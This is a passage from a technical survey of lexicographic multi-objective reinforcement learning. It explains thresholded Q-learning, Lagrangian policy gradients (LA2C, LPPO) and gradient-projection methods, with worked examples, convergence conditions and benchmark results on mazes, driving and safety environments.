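This recursion is correct, but it may give the agent no reason to reach its goal. Once a step has cost 20, further steps at 20 add nothing, so the agent can circle forever instead of crossing a passage that costs 30. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the number of steps and impose a very large penalty for running out. In their grid world, every cell costs 20 except two passages, which cost 30 and 90. With a limit of 200 steps and a penalty of 1,000,000, the agent crossed at 30. It also did so when it had to visit certain places in order, with total cost as the second objective. The paper illustrates each experiment with one simulated route.

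Because λ can only be 0, 20, 30 or 90 in this grid, each cell expands into at most 4 × 201 = 804 states. A running sum could take many more values. The penalty also acts as a fixed weight. The agent sometimes slips sideways and can't be certain of arriving within 200 steps, so the size of the penalty determines how much risk of failure the agent accepts.

### Where thresholds work without a running total

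If objective 1 gives a reward only at the last step, the agent has collected nothing before then, so without discounting the Q-value equals the final total. A fixed threshold therefore means the same thing in every state.

Deep-sea treasure, a common benchmark, has this form. A submarine moves through a grid with one treasure in each of ten columns. It gets the treasure's value on arrival and loses 1 for each step. One treasure is worth 2 and takes three steps to reach, another is worth 3 and takes five, and another is worth 24 and takes thirteen. No weighted sum selects the treasure worth 3. With a weight of 1 on steps, the treasure worth 3 beats the one worth 2 only if the weight on treasure is above 2, and it beats the one worth 24 only if that weight is below 0.38. Setting a threshold of 2.5 on treasure and then minimizing steps does select it.

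As Tercan and Prabhu report, Vamplew and colleagues found in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning clearly beats weighted sums when most of the good trade-offs are of this kind. Weighted sums did better when the agent also received rewards along the way, because thresholded Q-learning ignores rewards it has already received.

Tercan and Prabhu sort problems by the type of objective. An endpoint objective gives reward only when the run ends, while a path objective also gives reward along the way. A terminating objective, such as a penalty for each step, pushes the agent to end the run.

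| Objective with a threshold | Last objective | Thresholded Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint (find treasure) | Terminating (few steps) | Worked in Vamplew and colleagues' test |
| Endpoint, not terminating (do not crash) | Speed and comfort | Worked in Li and Czarnecki's test |
| Path | Any | Failed in Vamplew and colleagues' test |
| Endpoint, terminating (reach a goal) | Not terminating (avoid bad tiles) | Failed in Tercan and Prabhu's analysis |

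Each success is a single case study, and thresholded Q-learning can fail on other problems in the same categories. Li and Czarnecki's safety reward also penalised near misses, so it was not purely an endpoint objective. Tercan and Prabhu tested a six-objective problem of the first type, in which the agent makes five left-or-right choices in a tree and receives one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. Thresholded Q-learning failed to find the desired fruit, but their own method, which projects policy gradients, found it at a suitable setting.

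### Agents that never reach the goal

The fourth row of the table describes the ordinary task of reaching a goal while avoiding damage on the way. In Tercan and Prabhu's smallest maze, the direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour of four steps avoids it. The agent should take the detour and reach the goal. Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the Q-value on objective 1 is 90 for the direct route and 72.9 for the detour. On the tile beside the goal, the Q-value is 100 for stepping into the goal and 90 for bumping into the wall and staying put, since the agent can still step in afterwards.

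Each version of the algorithm fails in its own way:

- With clipping inside the update, only the step into the goal reaches the threshold. Discounting puts every earlier entry below it, so the agent always takes the shortest route and crosses the bad tile.
- With ordinary Q-values and a threshold above 72.9, the agent rejects the detour. With a lower threshold it accepts the detour, but also accepts bumping into the wall. Neither action beside the goal touches a bad tile, so objective 2 does not favour arriving, and the agent may stay there forever.
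- With slack, the detour needs a margin of at least 90 − 72.9 = 17.1, while rejecting the wall needs a margin below 100 − 90 = 10. Tercan and Prabhu show that both conditions can hold only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and designers usually choose one close to 1.

Removing the discount makes all these Q-values 100, so the agent can put off arriving forever, as in the earlier waiting example. Replacing the reward for arriving with a penalty of 1 per step doesn't solve the problem either. Vamplew and colleagues used no discounting in deep-sea treasure, but in that task the second objective counts steps, which pushes the submarine towards a treasure.

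Tercan and Prabhu found another failure that occurs even if the agent always reaches the goal. A longer maze has four rows of bad tiles between the start and the goal, with penalties of 5, 4, 4 and 5. Avoiding any row takes two extra steps. An agent that can take only two detours should use them to avoid the first and last rows.

A fixed threshold can't produce this, because Q-values rise as the agent approaches the goal. A threshold low enough to allow a detour at the first row allows one at every later row. Slack has the opposite problem. With the same reward and discount factor, a detour lowers the Q-value by 17.1 at the last row and by 13.9 at the row before it, so any slack that allows the last detour also allows the earlier ones. As with the safety checks, the agent would need to track how many extra steps it has taken.

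### Repairs that keep the Q-table small

Tercan and Prabhu tried three changes to the algorithm that leave the state as it is. They describe the outcomes without giving success rates.

The first switches to SARSA updates, which are based on the actions the agent actually takes. This should stop it from counting on a step into the goal that it never takes, but the policy oscillated constantly. The convergence proof for SARSA requires the agent to settle on the actions with the highest Q-values, and a threshold, by design, lets it choose others.

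Another change also gives the last objective a threshold, then returns to objective 1 to choose among the actions that pass both. When the agent is beside the goal, bumping into the wall and stepping into the goal are equally good on objective 2, so objective 1 decides and the agent steps into the goal. However, the result was highly sensitive to both thresholds, which interact in ways that are hard to predict. The designer also has to choose a threshold for an objective that was meant to have none.

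The most successful of the three, "informed targets", works only for two objectives. When it updates objective 1, it uses the action in the next state that is best for objective 2 among those that pass the threshold. Bumping into the wall forever then correctly gets a low value.

This creates a cycle. While the agent's policy is to step into the goal, the value of bumping into the wall once passes the threshold, so the agent may choose to bump instead. That value then falls below the threshold, the agent goes back to stepping into the goal, and the value rises again. A small buffer around the threshold can keep the policy steady while the values move, but the final policy then depends on the initial Q-values. Neither the buffer nor the method with two thresholds solves the problem of early and late detours.

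### A driving agent

Li and Czarnecki wanted to use thresholds with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. They found several reasons why clipping inside the update works badly in a DQN.

Clipping sampled values biases the estimates downwards. If the next state is worth 8 or 12 with equal probability and the threshold is 10, the average value meets the threshold, but the average of the clipped values is 9.

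Small errors in the network can also make a safe action look unsafe. Suppose a crash gives −1, everything else gives 0, the threshold is −0.2 and the discount factor is 0.99. The entry for a safe action should be −0.2. The update multiplies the next state's entry by 0.99, giving −0.198, which is only 0.002 above the threshold. If the next state's entry is too low by slightly more than 0.002, the result falls below the threshold, and the mistake can spread to earlier states. The margin shrinks as the discount factor approaches 1.

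They therefore learned unclipped Q-values and accepted any action whose value was within a fixed margin of the best. This margin, or slack, replaces the threshold, which makes the method a learning version of lexicographic value iteration. Their update also maximizes only over actions that the higher-priority objectives allow.

The agent drove at a simulated intersection of a major and a minor road. It had nine actions for braking, accelerating and changing lanes, and four objectives in this order: no invalid lane changes, no collisions, traffic rules, and speed with comfort. Hand-written rules handled the first and last, and the agent learned the other two. Another version estimated the danger from each of up to 32 nearby vehicles separately and used the lowest estimate for each action. The table gives the share of 1,000 random episodes with each type of violation, after up to 30 hours of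 training.

| Agent | Collision | Failure to yield | Wrong turning lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Lexicographic | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Lexicographic, one estimate per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The version with one estimate per vehicle learned a good policy in about 500,000 steps, compared with 3 million for the plain lexicographic agent. It also drove on a roundabout it had not been trained on, with a collision rate of 3.5%. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the weighted sum without much improvement, but acknowledge that a good set might exist.

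The lexicographic agents also had two handwritten objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priority order. The researchers tuned the safety margin by hand before testing. Even the best agent crashed about once in 28 episodes, although safety ranked above everything it had to learn.

### One network for many thresholds

Dornheim's gTLO keeps fixed thresholds and addresses a different problem. A designer who doesn't know which threshold is best would normally train a separate agent for each candidate. gTLO gives the threshold to the network as an input, so one network learns the policies for all of them. It also restricts the maximum in the update to actions that meet the higher thresholds. Updating each objective independently, as Vamplew and colleagues did in a tabular method, severely harmed learning when one network covered every threshold.

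Dornheim tested gTLO on a version of deep-sea treasure in which the agent sees only an image of the screen. After 250,000 steps, it found on average 98% of the ten best trade-offs between treasure and time. A weighted sum found only the two extremes, or 20%, and an earlier deep method with thresholds found 66%. Separate networks of the same design, one per threshold and trained with Vamplew and colleagues' update, also reached 98%, but gTLO needed less data. It first found the complete set after about 61,000 steps on average, compared with about 142,000 for the separate networks.

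The other test simulated deep drawing, in which a press forms a metal sheet into a cup. At each of five steps, the agent chose how firmly to hold the sheet. The objectives were an even wall thickness and low material use. Friction varied randomly between runs. gTLO again covered the middle of the range, which the weighted sum missed, and its results followed the requested thresholds more consistently than those of separately trained networks.

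Both tests give the thresholded reward only at the end of a run of limited length. Dornheim states that gTLO and other methods of this type are restricted to such problems. To remove this restriction, he suggests returning to earlier work by Peter Geibel, which Tercan and Prabhu cite as a precedent for their enlarged states.

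## Policy gradients with Lagrange multipliers

Action filtering compares every available action in every state, which is impractical when the actions are continuous. Policy gradient methods avoid this comparison by adjusting the policy's parameters directly. Skalse and colleagues add a priority order to these methods. The agent improves on objective 1 until it stops making progress, then improves on objective 2 with the level it reached on objective 1 as a constraint. A Lagrange multiplier, an automatically adjusted weight, enforces the constraint.

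### Policy gradients, A2C and PPO

Let θ be the policy's parameters and π(a | s; θ) the probability of action a in state s. Each policy gradient update raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

Advantage actor-critic (A2C) updates the policy using each action's advantage, A(s, a), which is its Q-value minus the expected return from that state under the current policy. Suppose the agent in the running example picks A, B and C equally often. Its average reward for obeying is 0.983, so on objective 1 the advantage is about 0.017 for A and B and −0.033 for C. The update therefore shifts probability away from C. The policy is the "actor", and a critic V estimates the value of each state. If the critic is accurate, r + γV(s′) − V(s) equals the advantage on average.

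Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually takes several steps on the same batch of experience, so the policy drifts from the one that collected the data. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by the ratio of the new action probability to the old one. The version that Skalse and colleagues use also penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much they differ, with a weight κ that sets the strength of the penalty.

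```
A2C:   K(θ)  =  average of   log π(a | s; θ) · A(s, a)

PPO:   K(θ)  =  average of   π(a | s; θ) / π(a | s; θ_old) · A(s, a)
                             −  κ · KL( new policy, old policy )
```

Neither formula requires a list of all the actions, but some actor-critic methods still use one. Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the route planner described earlier) built a lexicographic actor-critic for driving. According to Rietz and colleagues, it enumerates the actions and is therefore limited to discrete problems. *LPPG-RL* groups it with Li and Czarnecki's driving agent because both filter the candidate actions one objective at a time. Zhang and colleagues' method therefore enforces the priority order with a filter, as lexicographic Q-learning does, whereas Skalse and colleagues' policy gradients use multipliers.

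### The Lagrangian and the two updates

Let K1 and K2 be the quantities the algorithm maximises for the two objectives. For now, they can stand for the returns J1 and J2. Once K1 has stopped improving, the algorithm records its level, k1, and solves this problem:

```
maximise K2(θ)    subject to    K1(θ) ≥ k1 − τ
```

The tolerance τ is small and decays towards zero during training. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint into one formula:

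```
L2(θ, λ)  =  K2(θ)  +  λ · ( K1(θ) − k1 + τ )
```

The algorithm looks for a saddle point, where no change in θ raises L2 and no change in the multiplier λ ≥ 0 lowers it. If the policy violates the constraint, the bracketed term is negative, so the algorithm lowers L2 by raising λ, which puts more weight on restoring K1. If the policy satisfies the constraint with slack, the algorithm lowers L2 by reducing λ, which puts more relative weight on objective 2.

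With more than two objectives, stage i has one multiplier for each higher-priority objective j:

```
policy:       θ   ←  θ + βi · ( ∇Ki(θ)  +  Σ over j < i of  λj · ∇Kj(θ) )

multipliers:  λj  ←  max( 0 ,  λj + η · ( kj − τ − Kj(θ) ) )       for each j < i
```

The gradient ∇K is the direction in which a small change in θ raises K fastest. The algorithm keeps θ within a bounded region and, in practice, estimates K and ∇K from sampled experience.

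### One run with separated learning rates

Solving the stages one after another would work, but Skalse and colleagues point out that it can be slow and need a lot of data. Their algorithm runs all the stages at once at different speeds. Every learning rate must shrink at the pace that Q-learning also requires. Each rate must also become negligible compared with the faster ones. For two objectives, these schedules would qualify:

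| Updated quantity | Rate at step t | Value at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics (α) | 1 / t^0.6 | 0.00025 |
| Policy, objective 1 (β1) | 1 / t^0.7 | 0.000063 |
| Policy, objective 2 (β2) | 1 / t^0.9 | 0.0000040 |
| Multiplier (η) | 1 / t | 0.0000010 |

From the point of view of a slow update, the faster ones have already finished, and from that of a fast update, the slower quantities barely move. The critics therefore track the current policy, the policy settles on objective 1 before objective 2 has much influence, and the multiplier adjusts last. (The general algorithm has a separate multiplier rate for each stage. The description in the main text switches to the rate for stage i only after objective i has settled, but the proof needs that rate while objective i is still improving, so the table follows the proof.)

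The policy updates for all the stages add up to a single one. The gradient of each objective i gets this coefficient:

```
ci  =  βi  +  λi · ( βi+1 + … + βm )

For two objectives:   c1 = β1 + λ · β2      c2 = β2      c1 / c2 = β1 / β2 + λ
```

At each step, the agent therefore follows the gradient of a weighted sum, with a weight of β1/β2 + λ on objective 1. No fixed weight works in every environment, but this one changes during training. The learning rates alone raise it slowly. In the table, β1/β2 is about 16 after a million steps and would take about 3.3 billion steps to reach 80, the weight the running example needs. The multiplier λ raises the weight much sooner if the policy falls short on objective 1. The method is also easy to add to existing software, since the programmer only has to change the coefficients.

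### The running example with a loss of 1

Suppose objective 1 has settled at its best level, so k1 = 100, and the tolerance is 1. The policy takes A with probability q, C with probability p, and B otherwise:

```
J1  =  100 − 5p
J2  =  500 − 300q + 400p

L2  =  500 − 300q + 400p + λ · (100 − 5p − 99)
    =  500 + λ − 300q + (400 − 5λ) · p
```

Choosing A only lowers L2, so q = 0. The best policy always takes C when λ < 80, because L2 then increases with p, and always takes B when λ > 80. At λ = 80, p has no effect on L2, and the multiplier stays constant only if the constraint holds with equality, 100 − 5p = 99. The saddle point is therefore λ = 80 and p = 0.2, where the agent takes C a fifth of the time and gets returns of (99, 580). This λ equals the smallest sufficient weight in the single-reward reduction.

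The algorithm does not necessarily settle at this point. Suppose, to simplify, that η is fixed at 0.1 and the policy adapts fully after each change in λ. Starting from λ = 0, the agent always takes C, the shortfall is 99 − 95 = 4, and λ rises by 0.4 per update. λ reaches 80 after 200 updates, and the agent switches to B once λ exceeds 80. J1 is then 1 above the limit, so λ falls by 0.1 per update. From then on, the agent spends about one update on C for every four on B. Averaged over these updates, J1 = 99 and J2 = 580, which are the correct values, but each policy is either "always B" or "always C".

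Shrinking the tolerance makes periods of C rarer but no milder. At a tolerance of 0.01, λ rises by 0.499 during each update on C and falls by 0.001 during each update on B, so the agent takes C in one update out of 500. A smoother policy update would reduce the swings. Still, a designer who stops training at an arbitrary point should check the final policy instead of relying on the average.

### Why the tolerance cannot be zero

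The method relies on Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that strictly satisfies every constraint. At a tolerance of 1, the condition holds because "always B" has a J1 of 100, above the limit of 99. At zero tolerance, it fails because the limit is the best attainable value, 100, which no policy can exceed.

Slater's condition guarantees that a suitable finite multiplier exists, but one may exist without it. In the running example, any λ above 80 makes B the best policy at zero tolerance. Every finite MDP with a common discount factor has a suitable finite multiplier, because the problem is then a linear program.

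With continuous actions, a finite multiplier may not exist. In the example where the agent chooses x between 0 and 1, J1 is 1 − x² and J2 is 5 + 4x. A tolerance of τ allows x up to √τ, and the multiplier at which x = √τ is optimal is 2/√τ. This multiplier is 20 at a tolerance of 0.01 and 200 at 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero.

A tolerance of zero also causes trouble in finite problems. The multiplier changes by η · (k1 − K1) at each update, which is never negative if k1 is the highest attainable value, so the multiplier can never fall, even if it has overshot.

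Skalse and colleagues let the tolerance τ shrink to keep Slater's condition true at every step. They require τ to shrink faster than the slowest policy learning rate, so that the condition holds "in the limit". But τ is zero at the limit, so the condition fails there no matter how fast τ shrinks.

Errors in the recorded level create a related problem. If noise makes the algorithm record 100.3 when the best attainable J1 is 100, no policy can meet the constraint once the tolerance falls below 0.3. The multiplier then keeps growing and magnifies the noise in the gradient for objective 1 until that noise outweighs the gradient for objective 2. If the algorithm records 99.7, the agent can take C 6% of the time even after the tolerance has reached zero. *LPPG-RL* criticises the method because designers have to set its thresholds to match the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and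 repeated tuning.

### Measuring the level that the constraint protects

So far, K1 has stood for the return, J1. Skalse and colleagues introduce the A2C objective as the return but estimate it with log π · A, and they use the corresponding formula for PPO. These formulas have the right gradient for improving a policy, but their values do not measure how good the policy is.

A policy's advantages average to zero over its own actions. If the critic is exact, the PPO formula therefore gives zero for the current policy, whether it always takes B (J1 = 100) or always takes C (J1 = 95). The A2C formula also gives zero for these two policies. But for a policy that takes C 20% of the time and B otherwise, the A2C formula gives about 0.011 on objective 1, which is higher than its value for always taking B.

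An algorithm with a single objective needs only the gradient, but the multiplier update also compares the current value of K1 with a recorded one. If implemented as written, the PPO version can detect a drop in performance on the first objective relative to the policy from the latest batch, but not a small drop repeated over many batches. Using an estimate of J1 in the multiplier update, such as the average return over recent runs or the critic's value for the starting states, can avoid this problem.

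### A guarantee inherited from the base algorithm

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an algorithm such as A2C converges to a policy within some distance ε of the best when it has one objective, then its lexicographic version converges to a lexicographically optimal policy, within distances that may differ between objectives. If the guarantee for one objective covers only a local optimum, so does the lexicographic guarantee. At a local lexicographic optimum, no nearby policy does better on objective 1, no nearby policy among those kept at the first stage does better on objective 2, and so on, but a much better policy may exist further away.

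The theorem has four general conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters (formally, the policy is twice continuously differentiable).
- The algorithm uses the same kind of formula K for every objective.
- For a fixed policy, the critics settle.

The proof goes through the objectives in order. The algorithm optimizes objective 1 as if it were the only objective, because the updates for the others are too slow to matter. At stage i, the algorithm treats the multipliers as fixed, so the policy converges to an optimum of the Lagrangian. The multipliers then slowly converge to their optimal values, and the resulting policy solves the constrained problem for objective i.

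The argument that the Lagrangian is invex needs more support. Skalse and colleagues reason that if the base algorithm always reaches a global optimum, each K must be invex, meaning that its only flat points are global optima. They conclude that the Lagrangian, a weighted sum of such functions, is also invex. But a sum of invex functions is not always invex. For example, let h be any function whose slope stays strictly between −3 and 3. Then 3x + h(x) always rises and −3x always falls, so neither has a flat point, but their sum is h, which can have many local optima that are not global.

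The conclusion still holds if the objectives share a discount factor. For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is then the return for the single reward r2 + λr1, plus a constant, so the base algorithm's guarantee applies. This argument doesn't apply if the discount factors differ, for the same reason that the single-reward reduction needs a common one.

The distances from the optimum depend on how well the networks can represent policies and values. Skalse and colleagues bound the effect of an imperfect policy network by a formula that grows with the multipliers. In the running example, at a tolerance of 1, a network that can match any policy to within 0.001 could lose up to 0.001 × (9 + 80 × 100), or about 8 points of task return. The formula uses the multiplier for a slightly tighter constraint, here tighter by 0.1. Once the tolerance falls below 0.1, no policy meets the tighter constraint and the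 bound becomes infinite. The guarantee is therefore free of this error only if the network can represent every policy exactly, which is true of a table and approximately true of a very wide network.

### What the A2C and PPO results assume

Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to both algorithms. Their lexicographic A2C (LA2C) converges to a local lexicographic optimum, within some ε, under these conditions:

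1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. Under every policy, the agent can get from any state to any other. A permanent breakdown or shutdown violates this.
3. The critic is linear, so each value estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state, and it learns by a standard one-step method called TD(0).
4. No feature is redundant, and no weighted sum of the features gives the same non-zero value in every state.

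The last condition excludes a table with one entry per state, since setting all entries equal would give a constant. The condition comes from average-reward problems, where values are defined only up to an additive constant.

Their lexicographic PPO (LPPO) has a stronger result, since it converges to a global lexicographic optimum, again within some ε. The conditions are also more specific:

1. The policy and the critics are neural networks with two layers of weights, which start from random values.
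2. The critics can represent the correct Q-values of every policy exactly.
3. The training data come from the discounted distribution of states that the policy visits.
4. The states and actions are spread out smoothly. Written as vectors, they must not concentrate near any plane through the origin, so the probability of landing within a small distance of the plane must shrink in proportion to the distance.

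The error then tends to zero as the networks become infinitely wide, provided that κ, the weight on the KL penalty, is above 1. However, the bound in the proof suggests that κ must also grow during training for the error to vanish. With a constant κ, the bound leaves an error of M / (κ(1 − γ)) however long training lasts, where M is a positive constant that depends on the networks.

Large language models do not meet these conditions. They have many layers, not two, and developers usually start reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, so the initial weights are not random. Text is discrete, so a plane can pass through a data point that has positive probability. Nobody has shown that a model's critic can represent every policy's Q-values. Training also stops after finitely many updates, while both results hold only in the limit and require learning rates that become ever more widely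 separated. The theorem still gives a reason to expect the algorithm to work, but it does not bound how far a particular trained model falls short on objective 1.

### CartSafe and GridNav

The test on random MDPs described earlier also included LA2C and LPPO, with policy networks that had no hidden layers. Their results matched those of the Q-learning versions and are open to the same doubt.

The other main experiment in the 2022 paper tested the algorithms on safety problems, with a cost as objective 1 and a reward as objective 2. Besides LA2C and LPPO, Skalse and colleagues tested LDQN, which is lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. They compared these with three algorithms for constrained problems:

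- RCPO maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.
- AproPO looks for a policy whose average reward and cost both lie within given ranges.
- VaR_AC limits the probability that the cost exceeds a given level.

The lexicographic agents had to make the cost as low as possible, while the other algorithms had to meet these limits:

| Environment | RCPO: average cost | AproPO: reward and cost | VaR_AC: cost, with probability 0.95 |
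|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | at most 10 | 90 to 350, 0 to 10 | below 10 |
| GridNav | at most 5 | 90 to 100, 0 to 5 | below 5 |
| Intersection | at most 1 | 9 to 10, 0 to 1 | below 1 |

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithms solve slightly different problems. An RCPO agent with an average cost of 9 in CartSafe has done what its designers asked, so a lexicographic agent's lower cost does not by itself show that it learned better. They ran each algorithm ten times in each environment.

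In CartSafe, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole. It earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among the safer ones, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as standard DQN and A2C agents, followed by RCPO and AproPO, then LA2C and LPPO.

Skalse and colleagues attribute the low reward of LA2C and LPPO to their more aggressive reduction of cost, but note that some policies in CartSafe earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region. A lexicographically optimal agent would find one of these policies, so LA2C and LPPO were safe but well short of optimal on objective 2. LDQN had the opposite weakness, since plots of its policies show that the cart sometimes left the safe region.

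They also used CartSafe for two smaller studies. In the first, performance changed gradually as they varied LDQN's tolerance from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The second compared versions of LA2C and LPPO, including some that optimise the objectives one after another instead of all at once. All of them had similar costs, and LA2C earned more reward than LPPO. Training sequentially instead of simultaneously had a modest effect. This suggests that the separated learning rates do little harm in a small problem, but the study did not test whether they save data in a large one.

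GridNav is a large grid with a goal and a number of unsafe squares. The agent earns reward for reaching the goal quickly, incurs a cost for entering an unsafe square, and at each step has a 10% chance of being moved in a random direction. LDQN was the safest, but it earned no reward because it mostly stayed near the starting square. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. Of these, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, VaR_AC earned a fairly high reward, and RCPO earned a low one. AproPO did badly on both reward and safety.

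LDQN's behaviour may be partly correct. If every route to the goal passes next to an unsafe square, the random moves make each route slightly risky, and a strict order then favours staying put. The behaviour may also result from noise. LDQN's tolerance was 5% of the best Q-value, which is almost nothing when that value is near zero, so small estimation errors could have excluded the moves towards the goal. Abouelazm and colleagues warn of the same problem in driving, where strict priorities applied to noisy value estimates can make a car stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. The GridNav results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

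These tests used small networks with at most two hidden layers of 24 neurons. In the later navigation tests of *LPPG-RL*, LPPO did worse than a method that projects the gradients.

### An intersection where no agent became safer

In the Intersection environment, the agent has to drive a car through dense traffic. Skalse and colleagues gave it a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. They used larger networks, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Every algorithm ended up with about the same cost as a random agent, though the agents still increased their reward. Among the constrained and lexicographic algorithms, LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward, roughly as much as the standard DQN and A2C agents, which had no safety objective.

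This outcome may not violate RCPO's constraint, which allowed an average of one collision per run. LA2C and LPPO had no such allowance because their first objective was to minimize collisions.

The lexicographic policy gradients can behave this way because of the level they record for objective 1. If the collision rate never falls below that of a random agent, the algorithm records the random agent's rate as k1. The constraint then requires only that the policy be no worse than random. Most policies satisfy it, so the multiplier stays near zero, and the agent improves its reward almost as if objective 1 did not exist. LDQN can fail in a similar way if its network has not learned which actions cause collisions, because the Q-values for objective 1 are then nearly equal and all the actions may pass the filter.

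Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, since the agent still does something useful when the first objective is too hard. That description is reasonable if the first objective is merely desirable. But if the agent must meet that objective to be usable at all, the result is a more capable agent that is no safer than a random one. The theorem is consistent with this outcome, because a policy can be a local optimum on the first objective and still perform very poorly on it.

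A designer could guard against this by setting an absolute limit on objective 1 and training on objective 2 only once the agent meets it. Choosing that limit requires judging how safe a policy can be, which the lexicographic approach was meant to make unnecessary.

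## Policy gradients with projected updates

Lagrangian methods find the right weight on objective 1 by adjusting it over many updates, while projection methods calculate a new weight at every update. Projection methods make the smallest change to a lower-priority objective's gradient that ensures following it does not reduce any higher-priority objective, to first order.

### One projection with numbers

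Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of J1 and J2 with respect to the policy's parameters. A small step of size α in direction d changes J1 by about α · (g1 · d), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. J1 therefore does not fall, to first order, if g1 · d is at least zero, which means that d and g1 are at most 90° apart. Such directions fill half of the space. The update is the one closest to g2:

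```
if g1 · g2 ≥ 0:    d = g2
otherwise:         d = g2 + λ g1,    where  λ = −(g1 · g2) / (g1 · g1)
```

In the running example, let the two parameters again be q, the probability of A, and p, the probability of C, so that J1 = 100 − 5p and J2 = 500 − 300q + 400p. The projection is:

```
g1 = (0, −5)        g2 = (−300, 400)

g1 · g2 = −2,000    g1 · g1 = 25      λ = 80

d = (−300, 400) + 80 × (0, −5) = (−300, 0)
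```

Following g2 would make A less likely and C more likely. The projected update keeps the decrease for A but removes the increase for C. The weight λ is again 80, the smallest sufficient weight in the single-reward reduction.

However, the update doesn't make C less likely. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for all three actions, it stops taking A but keeps taking C a third of the time, which gives returns of about (98.3, 633). Projection only keeps objective 1 from falling below the level it has already reached, so the algorithm needs some other way to raise it.

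### Cones that allow for finite steps

The projection protects J1 imperfectly because steps have finite length. Suppose J1 = 200 − x² − y² and the policy is 10 units from the origin, where J1 is 100. A step at right angles to g1 ends slightly outside the circle on which J1 is 100. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of length 0.1 lowers J1 by 0.1² = 0.01, so a hundred such steps lower it by 1. Covering the same distance in steps of 0.01 lowers it by 0.1.

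Tercan and Prabhu address this in their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) by requiring d to be within 90° − Δ of g1. The allowed directions then form a cone around g1, and a larger Δ makes the cone narrower. With Δ at 2°, J1 in the circle example rises at every step shorter than 2 × 10 × sin 2°, or about 0.7. If φ is the angle between g1 and g2, and vertical bars denote length, the projection of a g2 outside the cone is:

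```
d  =  (cos Δ · sin(Δ + φ) / sin φ)  ·  [ g2 + g1 · (|g2| / |g1|) · (sin φ · tan Δ − cos φ) ]
```

At Δ = 0, this reduces to the earlier formula. In the running example, φ is about 143°, and a Δ of 2° gives an update of about (−286, −10). The agent now moves slightly away from C as well as from A, and its task return rises about 9% more slowly than at Δ = 0.

LPA uses the thresholded order, and an objective is "satisfied" when its value reaches its threshold. Each update has three steps:

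1. Find the highest-priority objective that is not yet satisfied, or take the last objective if all the others are.
2. Project its gradient onto the cone of each higher objective in turn.
3. Check that the result lies in all of those cones. If it doesn't, make no update.

If a step pushes objective 1 below its threshold, the algorithm returns to objective 1 at the next update. Uchibe and Doya's 2008 method also projects gradients onto half-spaces, but according to Tercan and Prabhu, it drops the most violated constraints, regardless of priority, when no direction satisfies them all.

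The cones often push satisfied objectives further above their thresholds than necessary. An optional rule therefore leaves an objective out of the projection while it exceeds its threshold by more than a chosen buffer. Tercan and Prabhu tested this rule on a two-variable problem in which F1 = −4x² − y² + xy has a threshold of −0.5 and F2 = −(x − 1)² − (y − 0.5)² has second priority. Without the rule, the algorithm reached F1 = −0.450 and F2 = −0.580. With a buffer of 0.01, it reached F1 = −0.496 and F2 = −0.554, but its path zigzagged as F1 repeatedly fell too far and then recovered. Both runs fell well short of the best value of F2 that meets the threshold, which is about −0.44.

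### What LPA guarantees and how it performed

Tercan and Prabhu prove that LPA raises the current objective at every update and never lowers a satisfied one, until no allowed direction remains. The proof assumes exact gradients, small enough steps, and objectives that are concave (curving downwards everywhere) and smooth. Smooth means that the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. For two objectives, when the gradient needs projecting, the largest safe step size is:

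```
α  ≤  2 sin Δ · |g1|  /  ( L · sin(Δ + φ) · |g2| )
```

At Δ = 0 the limit is zero, so the result gives no protection for half-spaces. The limit also approaches zero as g1 does, which happens near the peak of objective 1. Concavity is also a strong assumption, because an agent's return is not generally a concave function of a neural network's weights.

Tercan and Prabhu applied LPA to reinforcement learning by combining it with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient method that weights each action's log-probability by the return that followed. Their version runs one episode per update and uses that episode's total reward to decide which objectives are satisfied. A single lucky episode can therefore move the algorithm on to objective 2 too early.

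Tercan and Prabhu tested the method on two small mazes of a kind on which thresholded Q-learning fails. In the first, the agent's first priority was to minimise damage from bad tiles and its second was to reach the goal quickly. Seven of ten training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In the second, the priorities were to reach the goal and then to avoid bad tiles, and four of ten runs succeeded after 4,000 episodes. In one successful run, the agent reached the goal less often for a while as it learned to avoid the tiles. Tercan and Prabhu attribute this to policies that avoid damage by doing nothing.

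The third test was the fruit-tree problem with six objectives, with results averaged over three runs. Projection onto half-spaces failed to find the desired fruit, and projection onto cones succeeded only at a suitable Δ. The designer therefore has to tune Δ as well as the thresholds. Tercan and Prabhu expect a more stable base algorithm to reduce the sensitivity to Δ, but they did not test one.

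### Projecting onto several half-spaces at once

*LPPG-RL* drops the thresholds and goes back to half-spaces. With M objectives, the basic problem at each update is:

```
minimise     |d − gM|²
subject to   gi · d  ≥  −εi     for i = 1, …, M
```

Each εi is a small loss that the designer may allow on objective i. The default is zero.

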